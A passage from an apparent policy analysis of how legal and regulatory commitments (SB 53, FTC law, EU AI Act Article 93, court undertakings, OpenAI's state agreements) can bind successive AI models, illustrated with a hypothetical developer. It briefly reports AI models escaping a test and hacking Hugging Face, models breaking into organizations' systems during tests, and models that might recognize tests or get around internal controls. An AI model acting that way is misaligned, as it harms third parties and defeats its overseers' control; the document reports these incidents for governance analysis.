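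Several of these differences matter for successive models. A developer that broke its framework with Finch 4 and again with Finch 5 could pay three times as much for the second breach. Requiring detail gives the state more to enforce and may make vague frameworks riskier. A developer must also renew its disclosure statement when a model changes owners, which would at least alert the state to a sale like Harrow's to Corran.

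New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and the office can write rules. It may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Requiring them to send each revision on the day they made it would reduce doubt about which text applied at launch. It is less clear whether the office could also impose a waiting period, because the provision that lets it add requirements mentions reporting and publication.

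### Proposed changes and the threat of federal preemption

SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, thinks narrowing it was a mistake. One gap is in the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Other incidents must involve catastrophic harm, stolen or altered weights that lead to injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

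In August, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while training and evaluating their models, and to strengthen security to keep models from getting around internal controls. These duties would be in the statute, so a developer could not remove them by editing its framework just before a launch. They would bind later models more firmly than the present duty to follow whatever framework is current, but legislators would have to update them as the technology changed.

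Congress could displace the state laws. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). States could still regulate how people use AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so California could lose its power to enforce frameworks even if its legislature did nothing.

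The draft would replace these laws with a similar federal duty and stronger checks. Licensed independent auditors with full access to a company's records, staff and systems would review its compliance every six months, and the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Suppose Harrow skipped the promised tests on Finch 4 and sold it for sixty days before correcting the problem. If the breach counted as lasting all sixty days, the maximum penalty would be $60 million. Under SB 53, it would be $1 million if California counted one violation. A developer could still release several models between audits, but the auditors could check each one afterward.

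House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may now move faster than Congress, and Illinois has already followed California's approach, according to the Carnegie report. The state laws look safer than they did in June, though a Democratic Congress might write its own federal law.

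### When a broken promise is deceptive

Governments can also act against a broken safety promise under much older laws on deception. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

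A later model can make an old statement deceptive. Suppose a developer called Harrow says on its website that "every Finch model refuses to help with hacking", which was true of Finch 2. Harrow leaves the page up and launches Finch 3, which does help with hacking. A school that buys Finch 3 because of that page has a good case that Harrow misled it, and Harrow cannot defend itself by saying the claim was true when written.

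A promise about the future is harder to challenge. If Harrow sincerely promised thirty days of testing and later changed its mind, the original promise was not necessarily deceptive. The FTC would have a stronger case with evidence that Harrow never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after deciding to drop it. Once Harrow has taken the promise down and announced the change, new customers can hardly claim that it misled them about Finch 4.

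Existing customers may be in a stronger position. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold children's reading lessons. The company had collected customers' personal information under a promise not to share it, then changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to that information. The FTC treated this as an unfair practice, and the company settled. A customer who paid Harrow for two years of service because of its testing promise might make a similar argument when Harrow replaces Finch 3 with a less tested Finch 4. The comparison is imperfect because Gateway already held the information it had promised to protect, while Finch 4 may not have existed when the customer signed up.

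The FTC may soon test some of these ideas. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, after a press report that the inquiry had been under way for months (Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). As of October 1 it had not said whether it had found any violation, and such an investigation can end without a case. Two weeks after confirming the investigation, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and some of the companies' marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials would help investigators compare what the companies told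 customers with what their models did. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership than with regulation.

Deception law is poorly suited to promises about catastrophes. It protects consumers, but if an AI model helped someone release a virus, many of the victims would never have bought anything from its developer. Few customers read safety frameworks, so a company can also argue that a statement in one did not affect anyone's choice. SB 53's ban on misleading statements avoids this second problem because California does not have to show that the statement would have mattered to a customer.

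The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deception. It usually seeks an order against the conduct instead and can ask a court for penalties if the company breaks the order. If the FTC proved that Harrow had lied about testing Finch 3, Harrow might pay no penalty for that lie but face heavy penalties for repeating it about Finch 4.

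## European decisions that make a company's commitments binding

The European Commission can use a commitment decision to make a company's promise enforceable without first proving that the company broke the law. The company then can't change the promise on its own. The Commission has long settled competition cases this way, and since August 2026 it has been able to do the same with developers of the most advanced AI models.

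### How Article 93 works

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the power to make a company's commitments binding. The Commission's *Article 93* page gives the July 2026 version of the article. Suppose the Commission starts to worry that Finch 2 makes large-scale cyberattacks much easier.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, would probably begin by asking Harrow for documents. The Commission could then evaluate Finch 2 itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to ask for access to the model's weights and to make Harrow turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. If the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission could ask Harrow to reduce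 the risk. Article 93 of the AI Act also allows it to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Before making any such request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with Harrow. If Harrow offers during the dialogue to take measures against the risk, the Commission may make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The AI Office need not open a dialogue, Harrow need not offer commitments, and the Commission need not accept them. Harrow's main reason to offer them is that the Commission might otherwise ask it to withdraw Finch 2 from the whole EU. A commitment would let Harrow keep selling the model on terms it had helped to write.

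Only the developer of a model with systemic risk can use this route, and only by offering measures that reduce that risk. If Wren counts as a separate model, Harrow could settle a case about Wren alone this way only if the Commission had designated Wren as posing systemic risk. A dispute about Harrow's copyright policy would not qualify either, although the Commission could still ask the company to comply with its copyright duties.

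### Enforcement up to December 2026

Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Full enforcement for older models begins a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

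The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as August 29. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported by August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers that week. August 29 was a Saturday, and the confusion may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, made that weekend.

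Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than thirty companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The requests followed a summer of security incidents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, three Anthropic models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). On October 11, the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

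The Commission does not appear to have made any commitment decision under Article 93 by early December 2026, which is unsurprising only four months after enforcement began. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers, so it may well settle some cases through commitments. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The first commitment decision could also have a lasting influence, because later developers and officials would probably copy its wording.

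### Whether the Commission can fine a developer for breaking a commitment

The AI Act does not make clear whether the Commission can fine a developer for breaking a binding commitment. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine. The developer must have intentionally or negligently infringed a relevant provision of the Act, mishandled a request for documents or information, failed to take a measure requested under Article 93, or denied the Commission access for an evaluation. Binding commitments are not on the list, but the Commission must take them into account, along with commitments made under codes of practice, when it sets the size of a fine.

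If Harrow broke a commitment, the Commission could argue that the company had failed to take "a measure requested under Article 93". Harrow would answer that the Commission had requested nothing and had only accepted an offer. The procedural regulation gives the Commission some support, because it refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", the paragraph on commitments. But the same sentence mentions binding commitments separately, which suggests that they are not requested measures. The reference may also be a mistake for Article 93(1), which contains the power to request measures.

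The Commission could argue instead that Harrow infringed the Act by disobeying a decision made under it. However, Article 93 gives the Commission powers and does not explicitly require developers to keep their commitments. Courts are usually reluctant to find a penalty in a law that does not state it, and EU legislators stated this one plainly in both the EU's main regulation on enforcing competition law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. In the table, Harrow has worldwide annual revenue of €2 billion.

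| | Competition law | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express fine for breaking a binding commitment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of annual revenue | 6% of annual revenue | 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, on the four listed grounds |
| Maximum for Harrow | €200 million | €120 million | €60 million, if a listed ground applies |

Both of the other laws also let the Commission impose daily penalties until a company does what it promised. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but does not expressly authorize them.

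The Commission has slower ways to act even if it cannot impose a fine directly for the breach. If it has closed a case that could have led to a fine, it can reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments. It would then have to prove one of the four grounds, for example that Harrow had neglected its duty under the Act to reduce systemic risks. It could also formally request the measure that Harrow had promised, and fine the company if it refused. Either route could take long enough for Harrow to replace the model.

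Harrow could still be fined after replacing the model. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if it is continuing or repeated. Each formal step, such as a new request for information, restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, the developer has infringed the Act. A broken commitment could be part of that evidence.

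### Microsoft's browser choice screen

The best-known European case on commitments and later versions of a product concerned Microsoft Windows, which ran on about 90% of personal computers and came with Microsoft's web browser, Internet Explorer. In 2007 Opera, a Norwegian company that made a rival browser, complained that Microsoft was using Windows to push Internet Explorer. The European Commission took the preliminary view that this broke competition law. Microsoft disputed that but offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in its *Commission Decision of 16.12.2009* (2009).

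Microsoft's main promise was to show a "choice screen" to European users who had Internet Explorer as their default browser. The screen would offer up to twelve browsers, with the five most popular displayed prominently in random order. Microsoft also promised to let computer makers and users turn Internet Explorer off.

The commitments covered later versions mainly through their definitions. "Windows" meant Windows 7, including service packs and other updates, "or their successors". Microsoft had to make the choice screen available for each later version of Windows on the day that version went on general sale. The definition of "Internet Explorer" was broader, covering any browser Microsoft released in the future "irrespective of the name or trademark". A clause like that would stop Harrow from escaping a promise about Finch by selling its next model as Wren. Microsoft also promised not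 to circumvent the commitments "in any way".

All these promises, made in 2009, would last for five years. The European Commission reasoned that this was short enough for a fast-changing industry but long enough for users to learn about other browsers and for their choices to affect the market. The commitments covered Windows 8, released in 2012, as a successor. Windows 10 and a new browser called Edge came out in July 2015, seven months after the commitments had expired, so Microsoft never had to apply the clause about new names to Edge.

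Outsiders helped shape Microsoft's commitments. The Commission published a summary of the company's first offer and received 19 responses, nearly all of which asked for improvements. Some pointed out that nobody would monitor compliance. Microsoft then agreed to report after six months and every December after that, and to adjust the screen if the Commission reasonably asked. Article 93 of the AI Act does not require the Commission to consult outsiders before accepting a commitment. If it negotiated with Harrow privately, security researchers who could have spotted a gap in the wording might not see the text until it was binding.

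### How Service Pack 1 dropped the screen

Microsoft delivered the choice screen through Windows Update. The service used what Microsoft called "detection logic" to decide which computers should receive each update, according to CDRinfo's *Brussels to Investigate Microsoft's Browser Choice Commitments*. After Microsoft released Service Pack 1 for Windows 7 in 2011, the service evidently failed to identify computers that came with the new version as needing the screen. Computers with the original Windows 7 and with older versions still received it, according to Microsoft (2012), which called the failure a technical error.

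In its December 2011 report, Microsoft told the Commission that it was sending the screen to every relevant computer, which it later said it had believed at the time. Rival browser companies alerted the Commission to a possible breach, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *EC Fines Microsoft over Browser Choice* (2013). Microsoft did not realize there had been a failure until the Commission contacted it on July 2, 2012, according to Datamation's *EC Sends Microsoft an Official Complaint About Browser Ballot Problems*. It publicly admitted the failure on July 17.

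The Commission first charged Microsoft with a breach starting in February 2011, but its final decision found that the screen had been missing from May 2011 until July 2012. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* puts the number of affected users at 15.3 million. Microsoft estimated that the screen had reached about 90% of the computers that should have received it, but accepted that its duty covered all of them.

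In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, or about €37 for each user who missed the screen. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013), this was its first fine for breaking a commitment decision, after 29 such decisions under the competition rules. The Commission considered how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and the need to deter others, and gave Microsoft credit for cooperating. The fine could have been much larger. Microsoft's annual revenue was already about €43 billion in 2008–09, so the 10% limit was probably above €4 billion.

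The Commission had only to show that Microsoft had promised a browser choice screen and that some users hadn't received it. It didn't have to prove that including Internet Explorer with Windows was illegal. Microsoft couldn't sensibly argue that Service Pack 1 was a new product, because the definition of Windows mentioned service packs. That definition put the Commission in a much stronger position than the plaintiff in *TiVo*, where the courts spent years on whether a redesigned product was still the same one.

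The wording covered the later version, but Microsoft did not update its own systems to match. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose Harrow promises the Commission that a filter will screen every request to a Finch model, but its software applies the filter only to models on a list. Harrow launches Finch 3 and forgets to add it to the list. Whoever writes Harrow's annual report checks only that the filter is running, then wrongly tells the Commission that Harrow is keeping its promise.

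Customers would be less likely to notice this than Opera was to notice a missing browser screen, because Opera was losing downloads, while a missing safety filter might make Finch 3 more pleasant to use. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Act also gives companies that build products on a general-purpose model the right to complain about its developer. Both should help, but outsiders would still need a way to know that the filter was missing.

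The case also shows that a yearly report is a weak check on products that change quickly. Seven months passed between OpenAI's launches of GPT‑5.3‑Codex and Astra, so a fourteen-month lapse could have lasted through both models and into a third. National Law Review's *Microsoft Internet Explorer Saga* notes that the Commission had let Microsoft act as its own monitoring trustee, the person who checks whether a company is complying. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons thought there had been a good case for making Microsoft appoint a trustee. An independent trustee might have found the problem within days by turning on a new computer with Service Pack 1.

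### TikTok Lite

In 2024, the Commission used different wording for a feature it wanted to keep off the market. That April, TikTok launched a rewards program in Spain and France as part of TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app. Users earned points for tasks such as watching videos, liking content and inviting friends, according to EUbusiness' *Tiktok accedes to EU demand to withdraw Lite Rewards*. The Commission worried that the program could be addictive. TikTok had also launched it without first assessing the risks and reporting to the Commission, as European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* (2024) explains.

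The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act on April 22, 2024, and TikTok suspended its TikTok Lite rewards program soon afterward. On August 5, the Commission made two of TikTok's promises binding and closed the case. According to the Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), TikTok promised to permanently withdraw the program from the EU and not to launch any other program that would circumvent the withdrawal.

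Without the second promise, TikTok could have renamed the program, changed the tasks slightly and launched it again. The promise lets the Commission object to a new program based on what it does. Any breach would immediately count as a breach of the DSA and could lead to fines, according to the Commission's announcement as carried by EU Reporter (2024).

"Circumvent" is still a vague word. If TikTok paid users in vouchers for watching videos, that would presumably circumvent the withdrawal. A badge for opening the app thirty days in a row is a harder case, because it also rewards frequent use but has no cash value. A list of the features that made the original program harmful would help with such cases, but a company could design around it. The safest wording is probably a general ban on programs that have a similar effect, with specific features listed as examples.

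TikTok's promises have no end date, unlike Microsoft's. A permanent term makes sense for a promise not to do something, because TikTok can keep it indefinitely with little effort. But a permanent duty to run a particular test on AI models could become useless once models learned to recognize the test or testers found a better one.

### A commitment that would cover Finch 3

With these cases in mind, Harrow and the AI Office might agree on something like this:

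> For five years, Harrow will give independent testers thirty days to check whether Finch 2, and every later general-purpose model it makes available in the EU under any name, can help with cyberattacks. Harrow will send the AI Office the testers' results before each launch and will fix any serious weakness they find. It will not circumvent this commitment.

The Commission may not be able to accept such a broad promise. The dialogue would have started with concern about one model, and Harrow might later argue that a decision about Finch 2 could not govern a model nobody had evaluated. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, meaning they go no further than necessary.

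The opposing arguments seem stronger. Article 93 refers to commitments by a developer to address a systemic risk, and it does not limit them to the model that prompted the dialogue. The risk of cyberattacks would remain if Harrow replaced Finch 2 with an equally dangerous model. In a 2010 competition case about Alrosa, a diamond producer, the EU's Court of Justice held that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that these may go beyond what the Commission could impose. The Microsoft decision covered versions of Windows that did not yet exist. No court has applied this reasoning to Article 93, but a developer that had freely offered to cover its later models would have little ground to complain.

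Applying the duty to small models such as Wren might still be disproportionate. The parties could limit it to models that score above a stated level on a short hacking test, which would cover Wren if it had inherited Finch 2's skills.

The phrase "every later general-purpose model" matters because Finch 3 counts as a new model under the Commission's guidelines. The procedural regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if there is a significant change in the risks posed by "the general-purpose AI model concerned". If the case had concerned only Finch 2, Harrow could argue that a more dangerous Finch 3 was no reason to reopen it. The regulation lists its grounds for reopening only as examples, so the Commission might be able to reopen the case anyway, but the commitment should cover later models explicitly to avoid that dispute.

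Harrow would report at each launch because a yearly report could arrive after several models had already been released. Having the testers send their results straight to the AI Office would be better still. Microsoft's report was wrong because the company did not know about its mistake, so review by someone else would have helped more than a stricter duty to be honest.

The decision would bind only Harrow. Its rival Bexley could go on testing for five days, so Harrow would soon ask for relief. Microsoft's commitments allowed either side to request a review after two years if the market had fundamentally changed or the choice screen had manifestly failed. Harrow would want a similar clause, and would probably argue that a rival's carelessness amounted to a fundamental change. OpenAI's framework makes a similar exception when competitors are less protective, but Harrow, unlike OpenAI, could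 not decide for itself that the condition was met. It would have to persuade the Commission, and the thirty days would apply in the meantime.

The doubt about fines would remain, but the Commission could reduce it by recording in the decision that the testing is how Harrow will meet its existing duty under the AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risks. If Harrow then launched Finch 3 after ten days, it would break its promise and give the Commission strong evidence of an infringement of the Act, which is an express ground for a fine. Harrow could still try to show that it had met the duty some other way.

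## Undertakings given to courts and regulators

If Harrow gave its promise to a court, breaking it would be contempt, so the doubt about fines under the AI Act would not arise. Companies usually offer undertakings during a lawsuit, when they might otherwise face an injunction that someone else has worded.

### How an undertaking to a court works

Suppose a regulator sues Harrow, claiming that Finch 2 unlawfully helps hackers, and asks for an immediate injunction. Harrow denies the claim, but a full trial is a year away. Its lawyer offers an undertaking that no Finch model will give hacking instructions before the trial ends. If the judge accepts the undertaking, the hearing can end without a ruling on the regulator's claim.

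Six months later Harrow launches Finch 3, which gives hacking instructions. The regulator can go back to court, where it has to prove only what Harrow promised and what Finch 3 did. It does not need to show that Finch 2 was illegal. Harrow can't rewrite the promise, because only the court can release Harrow from it. A judge can fine the company, seize its property and in serious cases act against its directors.

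The wording is again the weak point. English and Irish judges require proof of contempt beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, and are reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear promise. A regulator that wants a quick result may also accept much narrower wording than it asked for.

### The Australian statutory form

In Australia, a company can give an enforceable undertaking without a lawsuit. Under section 87B of the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission may accept a written undertaking in connection with a matter it has power to deal with. The company can withdraw or change the undertaking only with the Commission's consent.

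If the regulator thinks the company has broken a term, it can apply to a court. If the court agrees, it can order the company to comply, to pay the government up to the amount it gained from the breach, and to compensate anyone who suffered a loss because of the breach, and it can make any other order it considers appropriate. Suppose Harrow undertakes to give every later model thirty days of outside testing, then launches Finch 3 twenty days early and earns an extra A$4 million by doing so. The court could order Harrow to pay the government the A$4 million and finish the tests.

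Breaking this kind of undertaking is not contempt. Harrow would be in contempt only if it then disobeyed the court's order, and by that time it might have replaced Finch 3. But the regulator's first step is easier than in a contempt case, because it has to prove the breach only on the balance of probabilities. It can also secure a promise before anyone has sued.

Section 87B does not limit undertakings to existing products, so a scope clause could cover every model Harrow releases. But the undertaking's subject must fall within the regulator's work. A promise not to mislead customers about testing would fit easily, while one about biological weapons might not.

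Other Australian regulators have similar powers. In December 2024 the privacy commissioner accepted an undertaking from Meta to set up a A$50 million payment program for Facebook users affected by the Cambridge Analytica scandal. No Australian regulator appears to have used such an undertaking to bind a line of AI models.

### X's undertaking about Grok

The clearest example of an undertaking to a court about an AI product is an Irish privacy case. In May 2024 the social network X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X included users by default, and those who objected had to turn the setting off, according to Silicon Republic's *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order*.

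Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads supervision of X's data use across the EU. According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, the regulator told the High Court that X had refused to stop using the data or delay the next edition of Grok. The regulator had therefore made its first application under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a company's use of personal data when people's rights need urgent protection.

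The regulator wanted an order covering the use of X users' data to develop, train or refine any AI system that X used, which would have included every later version of Grok. X called the orders the regulator sought "draconian" and argued that they would stop it from running essential parts of its platform. That objection was reasonable if the order would also have covered the software that ranks posts or catches spam.

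At a hearing on August 8, Justice Leonie Reynolds said she was satisfied that the application was urgent. She noted that X seemed to have accepted that users needed extra protections, but had introduced them months after it started using the data, and not for everyone at once. X agreed that day to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between May 7 and August 1, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). Five days later, xAI released a test version of Grok 2.

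On September 4, X agreed to keep to the undertaking permanently and the judge struck out the case, as the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced. The Irish Times reported that the permanent undertaking required X to delete the data as well as stop processing it. X's lawyer told the court that the company had already deleted it.

### What the undertaking left open

The two dates refer to when X processed the posts, not when people wrote them, so a 2019 post that X used in June 2024 is covered, but one it first used that September is not. The dates seem to mark the period when X was using data before all users had the extra protections. They make sense for correcting that mistake, but they don't protect against later ones.

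| What X might do next | Does the undertaking forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Train Grok 3 on the data it gathered in June 2024 | Yes, and X says it has deleted that data |
| Gather the same public posts again and train Grok 3 on them | Arguable |
| Train Grok 3 on posts from 2025 | No |
| Keep offering a Grok model that had already learned from the deleted data | Unclear |

Deleting training data is a good way to bind later models, because no future Grok can learn from data that no longer exists. But X presumably deleted only the copies it had collected for training and left the posts on its platform. If X collected the same posts again, the regulator could argue that it was using the same personal data, and X could argue that this was a new dataset.

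Deleting training data also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Justice Reynolds understood that X was using the data to train an early version of Grok, which she thought was "Grok 1". Whether X could keep using such a model depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. On the day the case ended, the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, for an opinion on this kind of question. The board answered in December 2024 that it depends on the model, particularly on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it.

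Twitter International Unlimited Company, X's Irish company, gave the undertaking. xAI, which developed Grok and was then a separate company, made no promise. Someone who knowingly helps to break an undertaking can also be in contempt, but xAI would have been free to train on European data from other sources.

### The regulator's later actions against X

In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X could lawfully train Grok on Europeans' posts, a question the undertaking had not settled. The commission described Grok as a group of models, so the inquiry was not limited to one version. By then X's Irish company had changed its name to X Internet Unlimited Company, according to Irish Legal News' *Data Protection Commission probing use of X posts to train AI*, but the new name would not have released it from the undertaking.

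In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another inquiry, into sexualized images of Europeans, including children, that people had apparently made with Grok. The 2024 undertaking did not apply because it covered the data used to train Grok, not what Grok produced.

The regulator intervened again that November. X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had begun collecting data about people other than its users for training in late October, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X model training on data from AI agent*. For example, if someone sends holiday photos to a friend who uses the agent, the agent may collect them. The regulator asked X to stop processing this data, and X confirmed that it had stopped. Dale Sunderland, one of the regulator's commissioners, said the regulator would keep talking to X before deciding what to do next.

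X stopped within weeks this time, compared with nearly three months in 2024. The threat of another urgent application may have helped. But the regulator had to notice the new practice and object to it, and UA.News reported a request and a confirmation but no new undertaking. Unless X gave one, it could resume the practice without being in contempt of court.

A broader promise in 2024 could have prevented this, such as an undertaking by X to give the regulator sixty days' notice before using any new source of Europeans' personal data to train any AI model. That undertaking would have covered Grok Bot even if nobody had foreseen it. X would have had good reason to resist, since the regulator's case was about a particular set of posts. But the regulator was in a strong position in August 2024, and it does not seem to have obtained such an undertaking.

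### The promises that brought Grok back in Southeast Asia

Governments can also accept promises made outside court and enforce them by blocking the service. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of women and children.

Indonesia restored access a few weeks later, after X Corp gave the country's communications ministry a written commitment to improve the service and obey the law. X said it had already restricted some features. According to The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision*, officials planned to test these measures themselves and would suspend Grok again if they found further violations.

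Malaysia lifted its block after X took what it called "additional preventive and security measures", and said it would keep monitoring the service. Free Malaysia Today reported that xAI told the Philippines it would modify Grok for the local market and completely exclude pornographic content.

The public knows these promises mainly from officials' summaries, which do not define Grok, give an end date or explain how officials would measure compliance. None of the three governments appears to have published test results for later versions, so it is unclear whether those versions comply.

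Even so, the threat of another block suits a product that changes often. A block covers the whole service, whichever model it runs, so xAI could not avoid one by replacing the model. The government also doesn't need to prove contempt or wait for a trial, though this gives the company less protection against an unfair decision. Blocking the whole service punishes every user in the country, and officials may hesitate to do it again once many people and businesses depend on the service.

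The Philippine promise carries an extra risk because it requires a local version of Grok. If xAI applies the local restrictions separately, its engineers could forget to include them in any update. Microsoft's browser choice screen disappeared from some European computers after that kind of oversight.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

Two American states instead secured promises from OpenAI about who controls the company and who can stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work, benefits all of humanity. It later wanted to restructure its business to raise money more easily, and its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's control.

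The attorneys general of California and Delaware had power over OpenAI's recapitalization plan because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She can therefore act on the public's behalf if OpenAI breaks its promises.

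After long negotiations, OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. California and Delaware agreed in October 2025 not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) details OpenAI's promises, and Delaware secured similar ones.

| Safety power | Its legal basis | Notice before a change |
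|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | A special class of shares | 21 days' notice to California |
| The company's directors may consider only the mission, and not profit, on safety and security issues | The company's certificate of incorporation | No specific rule for this provision |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | A 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board, and a contract with the company | Advance notice to California of any material change in the committee's authority |

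The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the safety information its directors get.

The committee can halt "the release of models or AI systems", and this power is not limited to particular models. OpenAI could rename a model, train it from scratch or put it inside a new product, and the committee would still have authority over it. The agreement could therefore govern Astra, which OpenAI released almost a year later, even though no one in 2025 knew what Astra would be able to do.

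The committee can also halt a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. If Harrow had had a similar committee when it cut its testing from thirty days to ten, the committee could have stopped Finch 4 on Thursday even though Harrow had rewritten its policy on Monday. The committee's power doesn't depend on the wording of OpenAI's frameworks, which is particularly useful because OpenAI has more than one. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The group considers the new framework weaker than the Preparedness Framework, in part because it makes outside testing optional.

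The agreement allows the committee to stop a release but does not require it to. It sets no test that a model must pass, so OpenAI could release a dangerous model without breaking the agreement if the committee honestly judged it safe enough. A no-worse clause leaves less discretion, but its fixed measure may become outdated. The committee can respond to dangers nobody predicted, provided its members are independent and well informed.

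### Who can enforce the agreements

California can take a dispute over its agreement to the San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't drop it as it could a published policy. But it sets no fine and gives outsiders no express right to sue. As with the Australian form, California would first need a court to find a breach and order OpenAI to comply. OpenAI would be in contempt only if it disobeyed that order. Jennings said she too would sue if necessary, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025).

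OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company only while it holds the special shares, and the nonprofit's own board can give them up. OpenAI must notify California before a change of control, but the agreement does not expressly let the state veto one. To stop one, the attorney general would have to use the notice period to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

The nonprofit's board also had almost the same members as the company's. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director, besides Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the safety committee. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the promise. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP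 means the nonprofit). If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count. That would be a very literal reading, and his appointment seems to achieve what both states wanted.

### How the agreements have worked so far

Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the safety committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others, according to Not For Private Gain. He said the company had not pushed back. The group notes that the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why. It also found no evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff.

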